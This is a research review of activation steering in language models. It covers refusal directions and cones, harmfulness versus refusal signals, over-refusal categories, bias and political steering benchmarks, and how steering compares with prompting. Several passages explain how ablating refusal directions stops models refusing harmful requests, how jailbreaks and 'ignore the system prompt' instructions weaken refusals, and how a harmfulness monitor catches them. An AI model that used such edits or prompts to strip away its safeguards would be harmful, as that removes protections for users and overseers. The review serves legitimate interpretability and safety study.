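Removing one direction can stop a behaviour even when other directions are also responsible for it. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model refuses whenever two of the numbers in its activations add up to more than 5. Harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0). Ablating either number leaves a total of 3, so the model stops refusing harmful requests. Adding 6 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request. Both directions are therefore necessary and sufficient, and so is every direction between them, including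 the difference-in-means, (3, 3). A researcher who found any one of these could run both tests and conclude that it was the refusal direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions like this in real models. They used gradient descent to search for directions that produce refusal when added and remove it when ablated, with as little effect as possible on answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

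r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular directions and none of the λ's is negative. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled affected refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in small models.

Their optimised single directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than the difference-in-means direction did. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore probably came from the particular vector they used rather than from the loss of refusal.

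A cone does not prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. The toy model has a two-dimensional cone, but it only uses the total. Even perpendicular directions can interact, because a later layer can read one and write to the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way at any layer, and found several. Each new one had less effect on refusal than the last, but they still had much more effect than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several at once had more effect than ablating one.

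This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal, though the number of separate mechanisms is less certain. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of their directions towards the same example responses, which they had produced with the original difference-in-means vector. The directions are also open to the same objection as Hewitt's vectors, that a model might never use them. The researchers partly answered this by finding text that suppressed one of the independent directions when added to a prompt. Input can therefore affect that direction, although they had to optimise the text to do it.

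### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The 2024 contrast confounded the content of a request with how the model was about to respond, because the model refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The resulting vector could encode harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or a mixture.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request.

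| The model's mistake | Most similar group at the end of the request | Most similar group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later they cluster by whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

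Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so a sufficiency test can't distinguish them. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", which would be very unlikely if that direction represented harm.

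The effect is also slightly odd for a direction that represents refusal, since a model that answers "No" has answered the question. A reader raised this in the comments on the LessWrong post of the same title. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce refusal words that fit the context, and that whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer was an open question.

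The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from how activations group. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the same kind of question on newer models. The harm direction reversed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It initially appeared to reverse 23% in Llama 3.1 8B, but reversed none in a rerun with matched vector lengths and a random-direction control.

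Other 2026 results suggest that the separation between harm and refusal depends on the model and the layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the cosine between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal is at most 0.10 at every layer. But *HARC* (2026), which covers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reports that the two directions are tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. A cosine from one layer is therefore not enough to show that a model represents harm and refusal separately.

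Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal can therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, their monitor for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

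### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline safe requests, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions were clearly different, with cosines between them typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had almost the same effect. At the strength they report for Gemma 2 9B, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of benign ones.

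The wording of the replies differed. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features that many categories share and a longer list of features specific to one or a few. This fits the toy example, in which different directions have the same effect because they all raise the same total.

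Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the time in categories unrelated to safety. The safety direction is therefore sufficient for refusal in general but necessary only for some kinds of refusal. Adding the vectors had not shown this difference between kinds. Arditi and colleagues tested necessity only on harmful requests, so their tests could not have detected it.

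*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled the comparison more tightly by using 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. Each set contains a question about something that doesn't exist, so the model can't know the answer, a request for something real but sensitive, and two close variants that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the figures from Joad and colleagues, perhaps because the matched prompts removed differences in topic, although the categories and models also differ.

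The two kinds of refusal still differ. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best case for the original account comes from Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that one direction captured refusals of harmful requests well across many inputs, and ablating it cut the refusal rate from 68% to 20%. It worked less well for mistaken refusals, such as declining to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The directions for mistaken refusals depended on the task, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the main direction. Ablating the main direction reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones, so this ablation is a poor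 way to make a model less overcautious.

### What the decision depends on

A model that represents harm separately from refusal may use only part of its moral understanding when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by activation patching in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with 42 pairs of matched requests. Patching only the part of the activations that encoded moral content reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on the model's moral judgement, but 24% of its effect on refusal. Patching a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. However, the sample was small, and the confidence interval for the contrast between refusal and judgement included zero.

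In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, patching the moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Ablating the refusal direction was also less specific in Llama. It barely changed how well OLMo-3 judged moral questions, but it lowered Llama's accuracy from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions in Llama had almost no effect. Tests of general knowledge and maths, like those in the 2024 study, are unlikely to detect this damage.

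Refusal also depends on signals that have little to do with the request. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that two models refused much less often when steered towards a compliant persona, even though the persona direction only weakly opposed the refusal direction (cosines of −0.18 and −0.28). Removing the persona direction in certain late layers restored refusal to about its normal rate, while removing a random direction did not. Zhong and Li tested only one random direction, but the contrast in Llama was very large. They also report that more than half of the steered replies in Llama were incoherent or fragmentary text, neither refusals nor real compliance.

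## Impartiality and social bias

A model's impartiality is much harder to judge than whether it has refused a request. Impartiality could mean ignoring stereotypes when the model has no other information, treating people alike when only their race or gender differs, or helping both sides of a political dispute equally. Researchers have found vectors that improve models' scores on several tests of impartiality, but on most of these tests a model can also improve its score by declining to answer, answering at random or avoiding certain words.

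### How BBQ measures bias

The standard test of social bias is BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA, 2022), which contains 58,510 multiple-choice questions about people who differ in characteristics such as age, race and religion. In an example from *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025), the police stop a speeding car with David Li and Timothy Schneider inside. The question is who was driving, and the options are the two names and "Can't answer". Half of the questions are ambiguous, like this one, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the other half, the text gives enough information to answer, and the correct answer is one of the people.

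For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

bias score = answer rate × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The answer rate is how often the model picks a person, and the stereotyped share is the proportion of those picks that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means no lean either way, and 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped person.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives this form of the published formula to show that the score combines how often a model picks a person with how strongly those picks favour the stereotype. Suppose a model always picks a person and 70% of its picks fit the stereotype. Its score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If it switches to "can't answer" on half of the questions, and 70% of its remaining picks still fit, the score falls to 0.2 even though the model's preference hasn't changed.

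On ambiguous questions this is still an improvement, because "can't answer" is correct. But a model that has become less likely to name anyone may also decline when the text says who was driving. BBQ's separate bias score for those questions excludes "can't answer" responses, so neither score shows the problem. A researcher has to check accuracy on questions that have an answer.

### Anthropic's 29 features

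Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how steering with sparse autoencoder features affects a model's benchmark scores. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features from the same set as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as ageism, gender stereotypes and non-partisanship. They applied each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and ran four evaluations at each strength. BBQ and a set of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration measured bias, while MMLU and PubMedQA, which covers medical research, measured capability.

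For all 29 features, steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the capability scores, but the scores fell steeply outside that range. Durmus and colleagues (2024) show how steering strength affects written text in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "Gender bias awareness" feature at strength 5, it wrote "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At strength 12, it rambled about men in elementary school teaching.

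Within the usable range, two features lowered the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. The researchers had labelled them "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance". Setting the second to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. This left accuracy on BBQ intact, while the neutrality feature reduced it slightly.

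Other features had effects that their labels would not have predicted:

| Feature | What the researchers measured | Change as strength rose from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias on BBQ | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias on BBQ | Up 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion choices | Up 50 points |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration choices | Up 21.6 points |
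| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration choices | Up 3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideology | Anti-abortion choices | Down 47 points |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion choices | From 32% to 50% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration choices | Up 24 points |

The anti-abortion feature moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature for immigration did. One reason for such surprises is that Anthropic picked the features by the text that activates them, which is not the same as what they cause. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias may simply make the model think about gender more, as it seems to have done with the nurse. The anti-abortion feature may also have been broader than its label. People who oppose abortion often want less immigration too, so a model that has learned from their writing could represent both opinions partly through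 a single direction for conservatism. (Prompting the model to take a side on one issue had similar side effects on the other.)

### Fifty per cent is not always balance

Anthropic interpreted the shift from 32% to 50% on abortion as a move to neutrality, since a model at 50% picks each side equally often. But models can score 50% in different ways. One might pick the anti-abortion answer on the same half of the questions every time, another might choose at random, and a third might always pick option A, which is the anti-abortion answer half of the time. None of these patterns requires weighing the arguments, and the score doesn't measure what any of the models would write if a user asked about abortion.

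Anthropic drew ten answers to each question, enough to tell consistent opinions from random choices, but reported only the overall rate. The increase in anti-immigration choices also raises the possibility that the "neutrality" feature pushes the model to the right. A model that starts on the left would then move towards the middle on both topics. Anthropic did not test this explanation by checking whether the feature moves a right-leaning model to the left.

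The two features that lowered every BBQ bias score are more promising, though they have a similar problem. If the neutrality feature made the model say "can't answer" more often, the model's bias score would fall automatically. The model would also get more questions wrong where the text gave the answer, which may be why accuracy dropped. The multiple-perspectives feature didn't cause this drop in accuracy, so it is the better candidate for real impartiality.

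Anthropic called the results mixed and listed the reliance on multiple-choice questions among the limitations. The researchers also steered the whole prompt, including the user's question, so a feature might have changed how the model understood the question instead of how it answered. They reported no control experiment with random steering directions, although the other features serve as a rough substitute, since few had such a consistent effect on bias.

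### Vectors for eight kinds of bias

Siddique and colleagues built vectors directly from BBQ, rather than searching for features that might affect bias, as Anthropic had to. They made one for each of eight kinds of bias in the open model Mistral 7B, using 300 contrast pairs per vector. Both halves of a pair had the same question but ended with different answer letters, one standing for a more stereotyped answer than the other. The researchers took the main direction of variation among the differences between the halves, chose the layer and strength on separate questions, and tested each vector on 600 new ones.

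Accuracy on BBQ rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for age, from 40.5% to 67.3%, and the smallest was for religion, from 51.2% to 58.0%. The vectors also had some effect on tests that the researchers had not used to build them. On CLEAR-Bias, which uses jailbreaks to provoke stereotyped answers, the share of answers without stereotypes rose by 8.3 points. On StereoSet, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the average gain was only 1 point, and the score for religion fell from 87.6 to 83.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 50.7% to 46.8%.

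The BBQ gain is hard to interpret because Siddique and colleagues reported one accuracy figure for both types of question. If half of the test questions were ambiguous, as in the full benchmark, a model that always chose "can't answer" would score 50%. Mistral scored 52% on average before steering and 65% after. A model could score 65% by answering 65% of each type correctly, which would be a real improvement. It could also score 65% by answering every ambiguous question correctly and only 30% of the others, which would make it nearly useless for reading a text about people.

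The results on the other tests are consistent with the vectors partly encoding abstention. The gain almost vanished on StereoSet, which has no "can't answer" option. Some CLEAR-Bias questions offer only two groups, but a model can still decline to choose, and this would improve its score if the scoring counted it as an answer without stereotypes. The evidence is only circumstantial, since StereoSet also differs from BBQ in other ways.

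### Answering less often or more fairly

Li and colleagues tested the abstention explanation, building on a finding by Buttigieg and colleagues (2026) that directions meant to capture bias can encode how confident the model is. They computed the mean difference between activations for stereotyped and other answers to BBQ questions, then removed that direction from five open models while the models answered 28,824 questions. In their main experiment, on Qwen2.5 7B, they subtracted eight times the activation's component along the direction. Ordinary ablation subtracts the component once, so this intervention reversed it and made it seven times as large.

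The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. The table shows the results for four of them. The fourth column, the lean among answers, is the bias score divided by the answer rate.

| Category | Bias score, ambiguous questions | Answer rate | Lean among answers | Bias score when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.420 → 0.071 | 92% → 82% | 0.46 → 0.09 | 0.066 → −0.005 |
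| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 89% → 54% | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 98% → 65% | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 85% → 49% | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

The problem is clearest for religion, where the answers the model still gave were more stereotyped than before, but it gave so many fewer of them that the bias score fell slightly. For age, about half of the improvement came from answering less often.

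Steering also made the model abstain when it shouldn't have. In a check of six categories, it switched 23.1% of answers to "unknown" on ambiguous questions and nearly as many, 20.8%, on questions where the text gave the answer. In the religion category, accuracy on questions that had an answer fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect, so the direction does encode something, but much of that seems to be willingness to commit to an answer.

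Abstention can't explain everything, because the lean among answers to ambiguous questions fell in 10 of the 11 categories, sometimes by a lot. The model may have relied less on stereotypes, or it may have chosen between people more or less at random, which would also bring the lean to zero. Random choice is plausible because steering at this strength did so much damage. Perplexity rose from 11.6 to 57.4, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.5% to 31.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

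Li and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test. A change in the answer rate accounted for more than half of the effect in only 17% of the 99 combinations of model, layer and strength. In Llama 3.2 3B, the answer rate barely changed, yet the model became less stereotyped in all six categories tested when the text gave the answer. They also built a direction for Qwen from the gradients of the answer scores. It changed the model's preference four times as much as the original direction did and the answer rate one-fourteenth as much, with little loss of general ability. The same method made the preference worse in Llama. Steering can therefore change a model's preference as well as its willingness to answer, but researchers can't tell which has changed without measuring both.

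Another reason a fall in the BBQ score is weak evidence of fairness is that interventions unrelated to fairness can cause one. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) covers 50 cases in which researchers compressed a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The compressed models gave fewer biased answers in 26 cases, and in 20 of those they also abstained more often when they should have answered. In one small model, biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points while unnecessary abstention rose by 16.0. Ordinary training has a similar effect. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly teaches them to abstain. Abstaining doesn't remove the underlying preference, since unfair preferences have reappeared when researchers steered models to refuse less often.

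### Changing only a person's race or gender

Another approach avoids the "can't answer" option by giving the model two descriptions of a person that differ only in race and checking whether its prediction about the person changes. If the prediction stays the same, the model is called counterfactually fair. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) used such pairs to build a steering vector on one prediction task and tested it on another. In most settings, the vector also reduced the effect of race on the second task, which is better evidence of transfer than a higher score on more questions from the same benchmark.

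The vectors that most reduced the effect of race also lowered accuracy the most. Vectors made from pairs that differed only in the person's race reduced the total effect of race by 0.089 to 0.154. Vectors made from pairs written by a language model reduced it by only 0.018 to 0.088 but hardly lowered accuracy. Most of the reduction was in the direct effect of race, so a steered model could still treat people differently because of something closely correlated with race, such as where they live. Whether such a model counts as impartial depends on whether one objects to that kind of difference.

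What the model is supposed to ignore matters even more with gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, asked eight open models to name the gender of the person in a sentence, and defined bias as the gap between the probabilities of female and male words. They built a gender vector from the activations, giving more weight to sentences with a larger gap, and removed it at one layer. In Mistral Nemo 12B, the bias score fell from 0.65 to 0.02. But about half of the sentences in the original data contained words that state the person's gender, so a large gap is correct for them. A score near zero on those sentences means that the model can no longer identify the stated gender.

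The transfer tests are more informative about stereotypes. In one, the model filled in a missing pronoun, for example for a surgeon. The gender vector still predicted the bias well in Qwen 1.8B (correlation 0.82), but nearly all of the new sentences registered as too female, so removing the vector left much of the male bias in place. Cyberey and colleagues corrected for this using the average activation of a third of the new examples. In the other test, the model wrote down a job for a person with a given first name. Before steering, it gave jobs such as software engineer, nurse and doctor at very different rates to people with male and female names. Steering with a similar correction narrowed most of these gaps.

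This is some of the best evidence that a bias vector changes what a model writes, although it covers only short answers from one small model. Removing demographic information is also not always the right approach. In other experiments, models made fewer biased associations when researchers made them more likely to recognize race, apparently because a model that doesn't recognize race also doesn't respond with caution.

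### Political vectors in several languages

Most research on steering political opinions uses the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about economic and social issues. The answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", place the respondent on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the test to seven open models in 14 languages. Larger models tended to be more left-wing and libertarian. The researchers then built steering vectors from the average outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and used them to shift the models' answers in five languages. They did not need to define neutrality to show that they could change a model's political position. The models could only choose one of the test's four options, so it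 is unclear whether the vectors would affect a written discussion.

Two later papers did score written answers. For Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, an answer is neutral if it contains as many left-wing as right-wing keywords, or none at all:

bias = (keywords for one side − keywords for the other) / all keywords found

Models from Mistral and DeepSeek wrote up to 100 tokens in English, Urdu or Punjabi. In English, combining vectors from several layers reduced bias on social questions by about 50%. On economic questions, single-layer vectors worked better, reducing bias by up to about 30%.

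The keywords are a poor measure of political opinion. "Redistribute" is on the left-wing list, so the sentence "Governments should never redistribute wealth" gets the most left-wing score possible. A sentence that calls for abolishing all taxes contains no keywords and counts as neutral. The researchers acknowledged that keywords miss subtle bias and also used a classifier, a separate model that rates how much an answer agrees with the statement. Mistral's economic score in Urdu fell from 2.5 to 0.0 on this measure, which is stronger evidence than the keyword scores.

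In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) used the classifier and extended the work to 32 languages. The model gave its opinion of each statement in two or three sentences, and the classifier scored each answer from −10 to 10, with an average close to zero counting as neutral. The researchers matched the activations for other languages to those for English so that they could use one steering direction for all of them. Steering brought the average closer to zero in every language, including from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu, from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese and from −1.10 to −0.37 in English.

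An average near zero can conceal strong opinions. In Spanish, the average before steering was −0.03, but its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 across the 62 statements, so the model had strong opinions that cancelled out. Steering reduced the standard deviation to about 2.1, so the individual answers became milder, or at least harder for the classifier to place. It is difficult to tell which, because none of the classifier's four labels is neutral. A balanced, vague or garbled answer could get a low-confidence label and therefore a score close to zero.

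The contrast pairs in both papers may also differ in topic, a confound that such pairs are supposed to remove. To make sure that the two halves of a pair were ideologically different, the researchers kept only pairs whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) had a cosine similarity below 0.15. But two opposing statements about the same tax would usually have quite similar embeddings because they share a topic, so this filter probably favours pairs about different topics.

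### Asking the model to argue both sides

A better test of political impartiality is to ask a model to argue for each side and check whether it does so equally well. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 11 unsteered models, covering 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten intended to be neutral. Another language model then compared the passages for and against, and rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance went the same way in all 11 models. Judge models from other developers rated fewer pairs as uneven, with the lowest figure being 2.8%, but they rated the same topics as worst.

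The researchers also measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against the topic. The position depended much more on the language than on the model. However, 88% of the variation was between passages on the same topic by the same model in the same language, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Unless a researcher tests many prompts, an apparent improvement from steering could easily come from the choice of prompts.

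Even this test partly rewards abstention, because the judge rates a model as even-handed if it declines to argue for either side. Researchers would therefore have to report refusals alongside the ratings. It would then be a good test for a neutrality vector, and the evidence would be more convincing if the vector worked on models that start out leaning in opposite directions.

None of the teams that built political or neutrality vectors has published such a test, so impartiality has not yet been isolated. Steering has reduced some specific biases, such as the difference between the jobs a model assigns to men and to women, and those results don't depend on a "can't answer" option. Broader claims of neutrality still rely on benchmark scores that a model can improve without becoming fairer.

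## Asking for a trait in the prompt

The easiest way to make a model impartial is to ask it to be. An instruction takes one sentence, needs no contrast pairs, and works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot access, so a steering vector has to offer something that a prompt does not. But prompts are poor at isolating a trait because they change many things inside the model at once. A prompt also makes the desired behaviour explicit, so the model may imitate the trait in a way that doesn't carry over to other situations.

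### Hiring decisions

Some employers use language models to screen job applicants. Earlier studies had found that a short instruction against discrimination removed racial and gender bias from such decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this held when the prompt was more like one a company would write.

The researchers gave models more than 100 real CVs from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each CV appeared with names that suggested different races and genders, and they measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the groups. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a detailed set of fairness principles, and the results were averaged over all four. In the simple version, the prompt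 contained little else. In the realistic version, they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

With simple prompts, the bias was about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. When the prompts included details about Meta, it reached 11 points in favour of Black candidates in Mistral Small 24B, and 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture includes phrases about people from all backgrounds, but the bias in the commercial models was about as large after the researchers deleted those phrases.

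The bias was also hard to predict. The racial bias disappeared when the commercial models had to reason briefly before answering, but it came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning, even for the 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. An anti-bias instruction that works in one prompt may therefore fail in the next, and reading the model's explanations won't reveal the failure.

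Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. They built one direction for race and one for gender as differences in means, using synthetic prompts instead of the CVs, and adjusted for how much each number in the activations normally varies. For each direction u, they applied this edit at every layer and token:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u. Suppose prompts about Black candidates average 3 along the race direction and prompts about white candidates average 1. Then b is 2, and every activation's projection is set to 2. Ablation would set every projection to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, ablation damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

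With the edit, the bias was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5, whichever company the prompt described. The edit also worked on anonymous CVs in which the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly white. The researchers had not used colleges to build the directions, so this result is good evidence of transfer. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small but by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

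Unlike many of the gains on BBQ, this one can't come from abstention, because the model had to answer yes or no. In settings without bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. But the edit did not isolate impartiality, because it makes race much harder for the model to use, whereas the prompt asks the model to ignore race. The edit would not reduce bias against a candidate with a disability unless somebody built another direction for disability. Karvonen and Marks also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would include, and they could not try the edit on the commercial models.

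### What an instruction does to the activations

A prompt affects a model's output by changing its activations, so researchers can compare it directly with a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had models write replies with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same replies through the models without the instruction. For each token i in the reply, the effect of the instruction is

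Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

An ordinary steering vector adds the same αv at every token, but the instruction's effect varies widely from token to token. When Heyman and Vandeputte told Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

They also measured how closely other interventions reproduced Δ, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no closer than leaving the model alone. Single-layer steering scored above 1 at the layer where they applied it, though the match improved in later layers. From layer 10 onwards, the effects of five instructions that asked for sycophancy in different words differed from one another more than the prompt's effect differed from that of a set of vectors the researchers had trained to imitate it. Much of what an instruction does inside the model therefore seems to depend on its wording rather than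 the trait it asks for.

This may help to explain the hiring results. An anti-bias instruction is only one part of the prompt, and a page about company culture may change how much the instruction affects the model's output. The activation edit applies at every token regardless of what the prompt contains, so it does not depend on the model attending to an instruction.

However, prompts may be at least as specific as vectors in their effects. In the appendix to Anthropic's study of 29 features, Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet these prompts with the same multiple-choice questions they had used to test the features. The table shows how much the share of anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers rose between a supportive prompt and the matching opposed one, alongside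 the effect of the anti-abortion feature.

| Intervention | Rise on its own topic (points) | Rise on the other topic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion prompts, moderate | 70.2 | 35.2 |
| Abortion prompts, strong | 55.0 | 7.6 |
| Immigration prompts, moderate | 47.6 | 22.3 |
| Immigration prompts, strong | 48.8 | 12.3 |
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | 50 | 21.6 |

The feature's side effect was 43% as large as its main effect, compared with 14% to 50% for the prompts. Durmus and colleagues called the comparison "not clear-cut", which is fair. The prompts were also hard to calibrate. The model chose the anti-abortion answer 83% of the time when the prompt said it generally opposed abortion, but only 68% of the time when the prompt said it did so in all circumstances, perhaps because it resisted the more extreme role. Increasing a steering strength can backfire too, but a researcher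 can at least vary it in small steps without changing anything else.

### Which works better

Most developers care less about isolation than about whether the model does what they want, and here prompting has a strong record. The best-known comparison comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at each of four combinations of model and layer. They took the concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. A judge model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for addressing the user's request (r) and for fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

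score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector therefore gets no credit for producing gibberish that mentions the concept.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, a vector trained by gradient descent, averaged 0.543, while difference-in-means averaged 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting the concepts but scored only 0.098 when used for steering.

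Later researchers have closed much of the gap. The table shows results for the same model and layer, Gemma 2 9B at layer 20.

| Method | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | January 2025 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | January 2025 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | January 2025 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained on pairs of replies | May 2025 | 0.892 |
| Vector trained to imitate a prompt, one layer | May 2026 | 0.903 |
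| Vectors trained to imitate a prompt, all layers | May 2026 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | January 2025 | 1.075 |

The 0.892 comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They trained each vector so that adding it makes a reply containing the concept more likely than an ordinary one, and removing its direction makes the ordinary reply more likely. Prompting still scored higher on larger models (1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma 3 27B), probably because larger models follow instructions better.

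That obedience is also a weakness, because a user can tell the model to ignore the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In another experiment, users did this when the system prompt told the model to avoid a certain behaviour. On Gemma 3 27B, the prompt scored at most 0.275 out of 2 for suppressing the behaviour, while a steering vector scored 0.734. The developer adds the vector to the model's activations, so a user can't remove it by telling the model to ignore it. Without such attacks, prompts suppressed concepts better than vectors did.

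Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, which outperformed prompting, learns a vector for every layer and, at each token, uses the current activation to set how much of the vector to add. They also tested it on the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At the strength where replies were as coherent as prompted ones, it scored 83.9 out of 100 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting, and it beat prompting by about one point in two Llama models. Single-layer difference-in-means vectors scored only about 29 to 35. The all-layer method did not consistently beat prompting on instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. For several of these instructions, a single direction per layer could not reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations.

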